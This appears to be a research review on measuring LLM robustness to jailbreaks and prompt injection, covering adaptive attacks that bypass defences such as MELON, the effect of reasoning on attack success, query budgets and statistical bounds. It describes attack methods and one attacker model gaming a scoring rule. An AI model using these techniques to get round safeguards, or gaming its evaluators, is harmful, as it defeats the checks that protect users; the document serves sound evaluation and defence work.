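| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive search |
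|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

(Spotlighting marks out the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. MELON looks for actions that the agent takes even when it no longer has the user's request. The other four are filters.)

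The top row shows how little a fixed attack can establish. Without a defence, the fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, while the adaptive search succeeded on 75% of tasks. A designer who tested a new defence on that model with the fixed attack would get a perfect score even if the defence did nothing.

The GPT-5 Mini results are also the best evidence in the defences' favour. Spotlighting reduced the attack's success rate from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard reduced it to 49%. Nasr and colleagues believe that running several searches in parallel on each task would raise these rates. This is plausible because individual runs varied widely, but they didn't test it. They also accept that filters are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks. Their results are strong evidence that none of these defences stops a determined attacker, but weaker evidence that none makes an attack harder.

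Attacks on MELON give a rough measure of how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent tries to take the same action again. On Llama-3.3-70B, a search that used no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, because some injections happened to work only in the first run. When the attacker model received a full description of MELON, it soon learned to write injections that had no effect in the second run, and success rose to 95%.

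This partly qualifies the view of Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks can't be automated. A language model can now read about a defence and work out a way round it. People still chose which attack to use on each defence and how to score it. In one case, the attacker model learned to exploit the scoring rule by repeating a string many times, so its high scores were poor evidence about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

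### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues compared the human competitors with the evolutionary search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both had attacked. The search succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries, while at least one person succeeded on every one. The competitors weren't told that defences might be in place, so they weren't adaptive attackers in the strict sense. They could, however, watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded.

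The 31-point gap exaggerates the difference in skill. Hundreds of people could attack each combination with their own ideas, while the program had a single run with no restarts. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success on every combination, a second run would raise the program's total to about 90%. The real gain would be smaller because some combinations are harder than others.

Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best succeeded on 75%, about two more combinations than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. Their effort also varied between combinations. It seems that the best individual was roughly as good as the program, and that a large and varied group was much better than either.

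The share of successful submissions in the competition is a poor measure of how well a defence works. With Spotlighting, 43.7% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 28.8% without it. The organisers gave prizes for the shortest successful prompts, so people who had found one that worked had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of it, which could raise the success rate even if Spotlighting didn't make the model easier to attack.

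These results date from 2025. Stronger automated attackers such as GPT-Red have appeared since, so the human advantage may have shrunk or disappeared for some kinds of attack. A varied group of people could still find weaknesses that a single program tends to miss.

### How much is a failed attack worth?

Nasr and colleagues call resistance to automated attacks "necessary but not sufficient" for robustness. A successful attack shows that a defense is not robust, but a failed one can only, in their words, "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

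A failed attack is still some evidence that a model is robust, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often the attack succeeds on vulnerable models. Suppose a tester thinks a model is as likely to be vulnerable as not. If the attack succeeds on 90% of vulnerable models, its failure lowers the chance that this one is vulnerable from 50% to about 9%. If it succeeds on only 10% of them, the chance falls to about 47%, which is too small a drop to change the tester's mind.

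Nobody knows this detection rate for a new defence, but testers can look for signs that it is low. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends running the attack on a similar model without the defence and on defences that other researchers have already broken. If the attack fails on these too, it is probably faulty. If a defence relies on randomness, the tester can fix the random choices and check that the attack then works.

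Passing these checks does not guarantee that a defence works. GCG worked well on Zephyr-7B but missed most of R2D2's weaknesses, because R2D2 had been trained against GCG. An attack's record on other models is a poor guide to how well it will test a model trained against it. The paper containing the checklist describes it as neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete test, and states that some useless defences would probably pass every item.

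Some attacks fail for a reason the tester can identify in advance. Nasr and colleagues left out defences such as CaMeL, in which an agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material. In most of their chosen tasks, an injected instruction could not have changed the plan, so the attack was certain to fail. Such a failure is much more convincing than an unsuccessful search because it follows from the design. The same design prevents these systems from handling tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads.

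Even these designs need testing, since an attacker might find a route the designers overlooked. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol for CaMeL and similar systems in which the attacker knows the security policy and optimises attacks against it. If attacks still almost never succeeded, that would be good evidence that these defences are stronger than the ones Nasr and colleagues broke. Protecting a chatbot from jailbreaks this way would be harder. An agent can keep a web page's instructions away from its plan, but in a jailbreak the untrusted text is the user's own request, which the model has to read to answer.

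## What do these attacks show about reasoning models?

A reasoning model samples a chain of text about a request before it writes an answer, and the answer depends on that chain. The chain is sometimes thousands of tokens long and often hidden from the user. Many researchers expected it to make refusals more reliable, because it gives the model room to notice that a harmful request is disguised or to apply a rule. It also makes robustness harder to measure, because it comes between the prompt the attacker controls and the answer the judge grades.

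### How a hidden chain affects the search

Let x be the prompt, z the chain of reasoning and y the answer. The probability of an answer is

p(y | x) = Σ<sub>z</sub> p(z | x) p(y | x, z),

a sum over every chain the model might write. Nobody can add up all of those, so a tester has to estimate the sum from samples. With an ordinary model, one query can reveal the probability of an agreeable first word. With a reasoning model, it can reveal only the probability after one particular chain, and the next query will produce a different chain.

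Suppose a model's chain of thought leads to compliance 2% of the time with one suffix and 4% of the time with another. Random search on log-probabilities normally takes one reading per suffix, which will rarely distinguish the two, because most chains lead to refusal and the first word of the answer is then almost certain to be a refusal with either suffix. A tester would need about 1,100 responses to each suffix to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

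Gradient-based attacks have the same problem and also take more computation. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) calls it infeasible to aim GCG at the final answer, because the reasoning before it can exceed 1,000 tokens. The researchers aimed GCG at the start of the reasoning instead, which tests whether a suffix can stop the model from reasoning properly but not whether normal reasoning can end in a harmful answer. In *When LLMs Copy to Think* (2025), one gradient search that had to recompute all the intermediate tokens at every step took about six hours for a single case. The researchers estimated that one broader version would take 80 days and another more than 8,000 days.

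Gradient attacks can still work against reasoning models. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The success rate was much lower when GPT-4o judged the responses than when a rule checked their opening words. When GCG fails on a reasoning model, it may be because the search was poor, as can happen when gradients are masked.

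### Which attacks still apply?

| Attack | Closed reasoning model | Open reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Only by transfer from another model | Possible, but expensive and noisy |
| Random search on log-probabilities | Rarely, because most interfaces withhold them | Possible, but each reading depends on one chain |
| PAIR and TAP | Yes | Yes |
| Best-of-N | Yes | Yes |

PAIR and TAP need only a small change to work on reasoning models. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, PAIR's attacker and judge receive the target's final answer without its reasoning. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports that giving TAP's evaluator the full reasoning would cost too much and make its scores less accurate.

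Best-of-N can be applied to reasoning models without modification. Each query samples a new reasoning chain, so even an unaltered request may get a different answer. But the model generates a whole chain before every answer, so 10,000 attempts can require tens of millions of tokens.

### Does more reasoning stop attacks?

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, provides the main evidence that more reasoning helps models resist attacks. The researchers varied how much o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned before answering, and how much effort the attacker spent. They did not train the models against the attacks they used.

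Most of the experiments did not involve harmful requests. In the main one, the model received a mathematics problem, a block of text written by the attacker, and an instruction to ignore that block. The attacker succeeded if the model answered 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. Zaremba and colleagues chose these goals because they leave no doubt about whether an attack worked.

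| Attack | Measure of the attacker's effort | Result with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Many examples of the wrong behaviour | Tokens of examples | Mathematics: success fell towards zero at any fixed effort |
| Attacker model, similar to PAIR | Attempts, up to 25 | Mathematics and rule following: success fell. Harmful requests: little sign of a benefit |
| Soft tokens | Number of tokens, optimisation steps and permitted size | Mathematics: success fell on almost all tasks, but enough tokens still worked |
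| Instructions planted in a web page | Number of instructions | Success fell to zero in most settings |
| 35 published jailbreaks | Not varied | Robustness rose almost steadily |
| Human red-teamers | Attempts per success | Average rose from 11.0 to 22.6 |
| Misleading images | Not varied | Accuracy generally rose |

(Soft tokens are numerical inputs that stand in for words. The attacker optimises them with gradients, which is impossible through an ordinary interface.)

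The human test is the closest to an ordinary jailbreak test. Forty red-teamers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced, until they had 20 successful prompts at each. About 1 attempt in 11 succeeded at the lowest level, compared with about 1 in 23 at the highest. The team then tested each level on the 80 prompts that had succeeded at the other levels, and the share that worked fell from 36% at the lowest level to 19% at the highest. More reasoning roughly halved both success rates, which is useful but far from enough to stop the attacks.

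Harmful requests were the main exception, as the attacker model found a successful prompt within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute these successes to the judge, because the attacker usually began by removing the harmful intent from the request, and an answer to the new version might not break OpenAI's policy. TAP's off-topic pruning is meant to catch the same drift. The explanation is plausible, but the team did not measure how many of the successes it covers. Putting requests into the past tense also raised the success rate of the many-examples attack from under 5% to as much as 25%, with no clear benefit from extra reasoning. The researchers again found that many of the responses were ambiguous.

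Attackers can also influence how long a model reasons. Zaremba and colleagues found that a "think less" attack could make o1-mini reason less and so become more vulnerable, while o1-preview resisted it better. Developers could monitor for unusually short reasoning, but attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than on typical cases, at every requested reasoning level except the lowest. The researchers call this "nerd sniping" and suspect that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops. Difficult cases might also cause both the long reasoning and the failure, so the comparison doesn't prove that the extra reasoning did harm.

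### Were the attacks strong enough?

These attacks showed a trend, but they were too weak to show that a persistent attacker's success rate would stay near zero. The attacker model had at most 25 attempts, usually too few to reveal a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per attempt. Best-of-N reached a 69.2% success rate on o1-mini after 3,000 attempts, so one of the two models in this experiment was clearly vulnerable to a longer search.

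The attacker was also a smaller reasoning model, and attackers weaker than their targets tend to do badly. The soft tokens gave the attack far more power than any real attacker has, but they had to work across many different chains of reasoning. The team is also less sure that it found the best soft tokens when it limited their size. Zaremba and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may exist and do not present either model as unbreakable.

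The attacker-model graphs may exaggerate the benefit of reasoning. They plot attack success against the reasoning used in a whole search, which ended at the first success or after 25 attempts. If that figure is a total, failed searches used more reasoning partly because they lasted longer. The other experiments don't have this problem, and they show the same trend.

### What if the attacker can read the reasoning?

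OpenAI hid the reasoning of its o1 models, but many open models show theirs. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the reasoning length from 100 to 16,000 tokens by cutting the reasoning off at a limit or prompting the model to continue.

When they graded only the final answer, they reproduced much of OpenAI's result. As QwQ-32B reasoned more, the share of prompt injections it resisted rose from about 35% to 75%, and its resistance to attempts to extract a secret from the prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. On harmful requests, however, longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them throughout.

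Wu and colleagues think the difference comes from the instructions. Their prompts told the model to ignore commands in the data and to protect the secret, so longer reasoning gave it more opportunity to apply a clear rule. A harmful request has no such rule and is often ambiguous. The experiment used fixed attack prompts and plain harmful requests, so it measures how reasoning affects behaviour under light pressure, not how it affects an automated search for a successful attack.

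The trend reversed when they graded the reasoning itself. On DeepSeek's R1-Qwen-14B, the share of prompt injections that left no trace in the reasoning fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. Robustness on harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%. Their explanation is that each extra token of reasoning, like each extra jailbreak attempt, is another chance for something harmful to appear.

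The direction of this result is partly built into the measure, since extra text can add a harmful passage but can't remove one the attacker has already read. The size of the effect is more informative. Wu and colleagues point out that the effect matters more for some attacks than others. A secret is exposed once it appears anywhere, and harmful instructions are just as useful in the reasoning as in the answer. But an attacker who wants an agent to take an action gains nothing if the agent considers an injected command and then ignores it.

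Hiding the reasoning is only a partial defense. In a public competition, people got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Models that use tools while they reason can also do harm before they answer. When Wu and colleagues simulated this, Phi-4-reasoning's resistance to unsafe tool calls fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an average success rate of 83.6% for an attack that puts harmful content into the reasoning but leaves the final answer unchanged, so a judge that reads only the answer would miss every success.

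### Does reasoning only help models that are already robust?

In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) suggest why reasoning helps against some attacks and not others. To obey a rule such as "ignore text in the picture", a model first has to understand the attacked input well enough to apply the rule. They therefore predict that extra computation while answering helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data, so training a model against attacks should make later reasoning more useful.

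They tested this on models that read images, because OpenAI's results had been weakest there. On one set of altered images, the attack success rate on a version of o1 with vision fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown.

In the main experiment, a gradient-based attack altered a picture until the model misnamed the colour, shape or texture of an object. The prompt told the model to trust a written description over the picture, and the researchers increased computation by repeating that description. The table gives the average number of steps the attack needed to succeed.

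| Model | Earlier training against attacks | No description | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The most robust model gained by far the most, in both steps and proportion. When the researchers limited the attack to smaller changes, the lightly trained model also gained more, going from 18.8 steps to 27.2. This fits the prediction, because smaller changes keep the image closer to the model's training data. But repeating a sentence is a crude substitute for reasoning.

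Another test asked the models to actually reason step by step about 200 altered images. This raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points for the model with no training against attacks, 9.5 for the lightly trained one and 11 for the most robust one. McDonald and colleagues count only the last two gains as significant, but the first two differ by just six images, so this is weaker support than the attack-step results. Their result for InternVL 3.5 is more relevant because it is a reasoning model. Thousands of tokens of reasoning helped it significantly only after the researchers trained its image-reading component to resist attacks.

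No experiment in this work involved text jailbreaks. If the hypothesis also holds for them, a developer couldn't replace safety training with reasoning, and test results from one reasoning model wouldn't reliably predict those of another trained differently.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

The best way to isolate the effect of reasoning is to switch it off without changing the model's weights. Alibaba's open Qwen3 models allow this, and two teams have measured how often the models' final answers to harmful requests were unsafe.

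| Experiment | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| | Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 30.9% | 41.5% |
| Latif and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) used 2,000 requests from a jailbreak collection, with Llama Guard as the judge. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) used other public requests, with one response per request and a Claude model as the judge. Reasoning made the answers less safe in all seven rows, although the difference in the last row was not statistically significant.

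Other results are less consistent. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that reasoning made the smallest and largest Qwen3 models riskier but the medium-sized ones safer. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B's share of safe responses fell from 75.6% to 52.0% with reasoning on. Wu and colleagues had found almost no effect from longer reasoning on the same model, but their comparison started at 100 reasoning tokens, not zero. Turning reasoning on may therefore do more harm than extending it.

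Switching reasoning off also may not eliminate it. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens on hard mathematics problems with reasoning off, compared with 11,394 with it on. These experiments therefore compare less reasoning with more, so they could understate its effect.

None of these experiments ran a search against the model. A frozen attacker gives a better test. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used one on GPT-5.6 Terra, a closed OpenAI model. The attacker had learned to write prompt injections through reinforcement learning, and it made ten attempts at each of 560 tasks.

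| Reasoning effort | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Medium | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| High | 17.6% | 43.6% |

More reasoning helped, as it had with o1, but only a little. Raising the effort from low to high protected about 27 more of the 560 tasks. Yin and colleagues saw the same overall trend on a second benchmark. They did not retrain the attacker for each level, so an attacker that adapted to high effort might have removed the difference.

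*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) found the opposite on Qwen-Flash, where turning on reasoning made prompt injection more successful in nearly every scenario. The researchers suggest that reasoning made the model better at carrying out the injected task but not at spotting the attack. OpenAI's models may do better because they learned in training which instructions to ignore, which would also fit McDonald and colleagues' hypothesis. But the two experiments used different attacks and models, so neither can confirm this explanation.

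### Reasoning, safety training or a filter?

A low attack success rate on a closed reasoning model may have nothing to do with its reasoning. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) ran an automated black-box attack on HarmBench requests with GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning. The attack succeeded on 14% of requests at the minimal level, 23% at the low level and 0% at the medium level. However, at the medium level GPT-5's interface rejected most of the prompts with an error and returned no text, and the researchers suspect that a separate safety system was responsible. If that system wasn't active at the other levels, the three results aren't for the same target. The same attack succeeded on 95.5% of requests with GPT-OSS-20B and 87.5% with GPT-OSS-120B, so reasoning alone did not protect OpenAI's open models.

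Missing responses also affect the largest 2026 test of PAIR and TAP. The updated version of *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* adds Claude Fable 5.1 to the two Anthropic models that Franco had already attacked. TAP ran for three rounds with three variations per prompt, keeping four prompts each time, so it could use at most 24 queries per request, while PAIR could use up to 96. A response counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models classified it as one.

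| Attack and responses counted | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, all | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| TAP, excluding empty responses | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, all | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Persuasion, excluding empty responses | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

(PAIR succeeded on 7.7% of requests with Opus 4.8 and 4.7% with Fable 5, but neither run covered every type of request.)

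Fable 5 returned text for only 56% of the TAP and persuasion attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that most of Fable 5's advantage against TAP came from declining to respond. That may be right, but the second and fourth rows compare different sets of requests. If Fable 5 gave empty responses mainly to the most dangerous prompts, leaving them out removes the cases where it did best. We also can't tell from an empty response whether the model or a filter stopped the attack. The persuasion results are clearer, because Fable 5.1 did much worse than Fable 5 whether or not empty responses counted, though Fable 5.1 also faced a newer attacker model. The three targets differ in more than their reasoning, so the experiment can't measure what reasoning contributed.

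Open models provide better evidence about training because their developers publish versions from different stages. Latif and colleagues compared two branches of OLMo 3 that start from the same base model. On one set of requests, the final version of the reasoning branch gave unsafe answers 7.6% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the ordinary branch. The two branches were trained on different data, so reasoning may not be the cause. Both also became less safe during a stage that trains the model on people's preferences between answers. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found a similar pattern with PAIR and GCG on Tulu 3. The version trained only on example responses was the most robust, and neither attack reached a 50% success rate on it within the budget. The later versions, including one trained on problems with checkable answers, were easier to break.

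Safety training can also make a very large difference to a model that already reasons. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tested two open reasoning models before and after extra safety training. It used a fixed set of jailbreak templates as the weak attack and an attacker model trained against each target as the strong one.

| Target | Fixed templates, before | Trained attacker, before | Trained attacker, after method 1 | Trained attacker, after method 2 |
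|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12% | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30% | 97% | 0% | 15% |

(Method 1 is the activation consistency training of the title, and method 2 is an alternative that the researchers call BCT.)

The first two columns show that fixed templates can badly understate a reasoning model's vulnerability. Both models could reason throughout, so reasoning alone can't explain the fall in the last two columns. The 15% figure combines a 67% success rate on the 15 requests the attacker had trained on with a 6% rate on the 85 new ones.

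The rates near zero are harder to interpret, because the researchers trained each attacker from scratch against its target model, and an attacker that learns only from its successes learns nothing if every attempt fails. Yin and colleagues ran into this problem with GPT-5.6 Terra. Two standard training methods produced attackers that never succeeded, but an attacker first trained against easier models reached an ASR@10 of 45%. Without further training, it also reached 47.3% on the newer GPT-6 Luna, but only 7.3% on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust model in its family. The safety-trained models in the table might therefore be much more robust, or their attackers might never have started learning.

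Best-of-N avoids this problem because it doesn't learn from earlier attempts. None of these experiments ran it for thousands of attempts on a current frontier model at several levels of reasoning. That test would show whether extra reasoning makes harmful answers to some requests impossible or just rarer, which 10 or 25 attempts can't show.

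## How many queries does a credible evaluation need?

When an attack succeeds, the tester needs only enough queries to find a jailbreak and confirm it. The query budget matters when the attack fails, because a longer search might have succeeded. Published query budgets differ by a factor of almost 3,000.

| Attack | Maximum queries per request | Where the limit comes from |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 90 | 30 conversations of three rounds |
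| TAP | 340 | One tree of ten rounds |
| Best-of-N | 10,000 | One query per altered version |
| Random search on log-probabilities | 100,000 | 10,000 iterations, with up to ten restarts |
| GCG | about 256,000 | 500 steps of 512 candidates |

GCG makes all those queries to improve a suffix of only 20 tokens, as Nasr and colleagues point out. But it sends them to the tester's own copy of an open model, so there are no per-request fees or account bans.

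### What a query costs

Query costs vary greatly between attacks such as PAL, which requests single tokens, and TAP, which requests full responses. Dividing an attack's published cost by its published query count gives a rough price per query.

| Attack and target | Queries | Cost | Cost per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Vicuna | 10 | under $0.03 | under 0.3 cents |
| TAP on GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29 | $1.68 | 5.8 cents |
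| PAL on GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3,700 | $0.53 | 0.014 cents |
| UK AISI's attack on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | 660,000 | $330 | 0.05 cents |
| UK AISI's attack on OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5 | 800,000 | $210 | 0.03 cents |

The first three rows are averages for a successful jailbreak of one request. The last two come from UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, and each covers a whole search for a jailbreak that works on many requests. (UK AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Constitutional Classifiers are filters that screen conversations with Anthropic's models.)

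A TAP query cost about 400 times as much as a PAL query. The dollar figures exclude labour. UK AISI spent months developing its attack, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help.

Some researchers measure all the computation an attack uses instead of counting its queries. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, object that nobody outside the company running a closed model can measure the computation behind its responses. They also argue that calls to the target and calls to the attacker model aren't interchangeable, because only calls to the target use up the attacker's access and risk detection. They set the same limit on target queries for every attack and report attacker calls separately.

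Counting calls to the attacker model separately from queries to the target matters because TAP's pruning reduces only the queries. In one test, each attack could send at most 20 queries per request, yet TAP called its attacker model an average of 50 times.

Reasoning also increases the compute needed per query. He and colleagues let ordinary models generate up to 1,024 tokens per query and reasoning models up to 3,072, so the same number of queries could produce three times as much text.

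### The same limit for every attack

With a limit of 100 queries per request, He and colleagues compared 11 attacks on 200 HarmBench requests. These are the success rates for the three attacks in the budget table that need only text.

| Target | Best-of-N | TAP | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 92% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93% | 95% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92% | 58% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 23% | 31% |
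| GPT-4o | 55% | 85% | 79% |

Best-of-N did at least as well as TAP on most of the open models, and it does not need an attacker model. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP led 61% to 44% after five queries, but Best-of-N had overtaken it by 100 queries, so a table with only one of those limits would not show that the ranking depends on the number of queries.

Equal query limits don't make the attacks equally strong. PAIR and TAP used Qwen2.5-7B as the attacker, a small model much weaker than several of the targets, and this gap could explain much of their poor performance on GPT-OSS-120B. Llama Guard 4 graded every response, and Best-of-N gives a judge many chances to make a mistake. He et al. acknowledge that their query count omits token prices and the work of writing templates by hand, and they have not yet extended the method to multi-turn attacks.

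### Better prompts or more responses?

A tester with a fixed budget can use it to improve a prompt or to sample more responses to the prompts it already has. Most attacks that optimise a prompt use nearly all of their budget on the optimisation. In GCG, for example, generating the final response takes less than 0.01% of the computation.

In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off between optimizing a prompt and sampling more responses to it, using four open models and 100 HarmBench requests. One step of GCG took about as much computation as sampling 92 responses of 256 tokens each, and one step of PAIR took about as much as sampling 35.

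| Target | 250 steps, 1 response | 5 steps, 50 responses | 250 steps, 50 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 44% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 46% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B with extra safety training | 4% | 4% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 7% | 11% |

At 92 responses per step, the search in the first column uses the equivalent of about 23,000 responses, and the one in the second uses about 510. The smaller search succeeded more often on the first two models. On the specially trained Llama 2, neither approach worked alone, but together they succeeded on more than half the requests. Sampling more responses is therefore an efficient way to find weaknesses in a vulnerable model, but a robust one may also require a long search for a better prompt.

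The ranking of the first two models also changes. Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 after one response and less safe after 50.

Beyer and colleagues also checked whether prompts improved during the search. Only GCG's improved consistently, while PAIR's improved to a lesser extent. For the other attacks, later prompts did little better than the first, so a late success may have been due more to the extra attempt than to a better prompt. All four models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the best division could differ for a frontier model.

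One response is a poor measure of a prompt. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) graded ten responses to each prompt for harm. For nearly one in five prompts, the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a tester makes n independent attempts at one request and none succeeds. If each attempt has probability p of success, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting that to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

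p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The result is an upper bound on p with 95% confidence, meaning that if p were any higher, a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time. The true p could be far lower, or zero.

An attacker who makes N attempts of the same kind then succeeds with probability at most

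1 − 0.05<sup>N/n</sup>.

Only the ratio of the attacker's attempts to the tester's matters.

| Clean attempts by the tester | Bound on p | Attacker with 100 attempts | Attacker with 1,000 attempts | Attacker with 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

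Even if 10,000 jailbreak attempts all fail, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts could still have a 26% chance of success. A tester who makes only as many attempts as the attacker and finds no jailbreak has ruled out very little.

By the same formula, a tester needs about 58 × N attempts with no successes to show with 95% confidence that an attacker with N attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding. For an attacker with 1,000 attempts, that is roughly 58,000 attempts per request, or 5.8 million for a set of 100 requests. Those 5.8 million attempts would cost about $2,900 at the price per query of UK AISI's attack on Constitutional Classifiers, and about $340,000 at TAP's. Few testers will pay for that, so most will have to extrapolate from a smaller sample and accept the assumptions this requires.

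Adding up attempts across requests doesn't solve the problem. If 100 attempts on each of 100 requests all fail, the total is 10,000 failures, and the average p over the set is probably below 0.03%. But one request could still have a p of 2%, since 100 attempts at that rate would all fail 13% of the time. An attacker targeting that request would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts.

The bound for each request allows a 5% chance of error, and these chances add up over a set of 50 requests. For a bound that covers all 50 at once with 95% confidence, the tester should use about 7/n instead of 3/n.

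The number of requests tested also limits what an evaluation can show. If an attack fails on all 50 requests chosen at random from a larger collection, up to 5.8% of that collection could still be vulnerable to the same attack at the same budget (at 95% confidence). More attempts at the same 50 requests would not lower that figure.

### When attempts are not independent

The sample size in the rule of three can be the number of separate searches, but not the number of queries, because each prompt in PAIR, TAP, random search and GCG depends on earlier ones.

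| Attack | Maximum queries | Separate searches | Bound on a search's chance of success after none succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 90 | 30 | 10% |
| TAP | 340 | 1 | 95% |
| Best-of-N | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| Random search | 100,000 | 10 | 26% |
| GCG | 256,000 | 1 | 95% |

One failed GCG run uses 256,000 queries and still leaves open that runs with different random choices would succeed 95% of the time. If PAIR fails, its 90 queries put a much tighter bound on the success rate per conversation, because they are spread over 30 conversations that each start afresh. Those conversations use three sets of instructions, so the bound applies to the average success rate across the three. A GCG run may still be much more likely to succeed than a PAIR conversation, so the tighter bound doesn't make PAIR the stronger test. A tester who wants to rely on a failed search should repeat the whole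 search several times.

Attempts can also be less varied than they look. If a fixed seed produces the same response 100 times, the effective sample size is close to 1.

A judge that misses successful jailbreaks also weakens the bound. In a test described below, automated judges missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that people had identified. If such misses are random, the bound rises from 3/n to about 3.9/n, and the 26% in the earlier example becomes 32%.

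The calculation also assumes that the attacker will do what the tester did. Willison (2026) discusses an AI assistant that withstood 6,000 prompt-injection attempts. By the rule of three, another attempt drawn from the same mix would succeed less than 0.05% of the time. Willison objects that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through, and no calculation based on those 6,000 attempts can rule that out.

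### Whose budget should the test match?

He and colleagues want a fixed query limit so that results are comparable. A limit of 100 queries is enough to show which of two attacks makes better use of them, but that number has no special connection to the harm an attacker could do.

A second view is that the budget should match the effort a real attacker could put in. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer might do this. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable.) Experts choose a representative set of harmful requests, and each member of a red team tries to get the model to answer them. The developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time each person spent, then adjusts the curves for defences tested separately, such as closing accounts.

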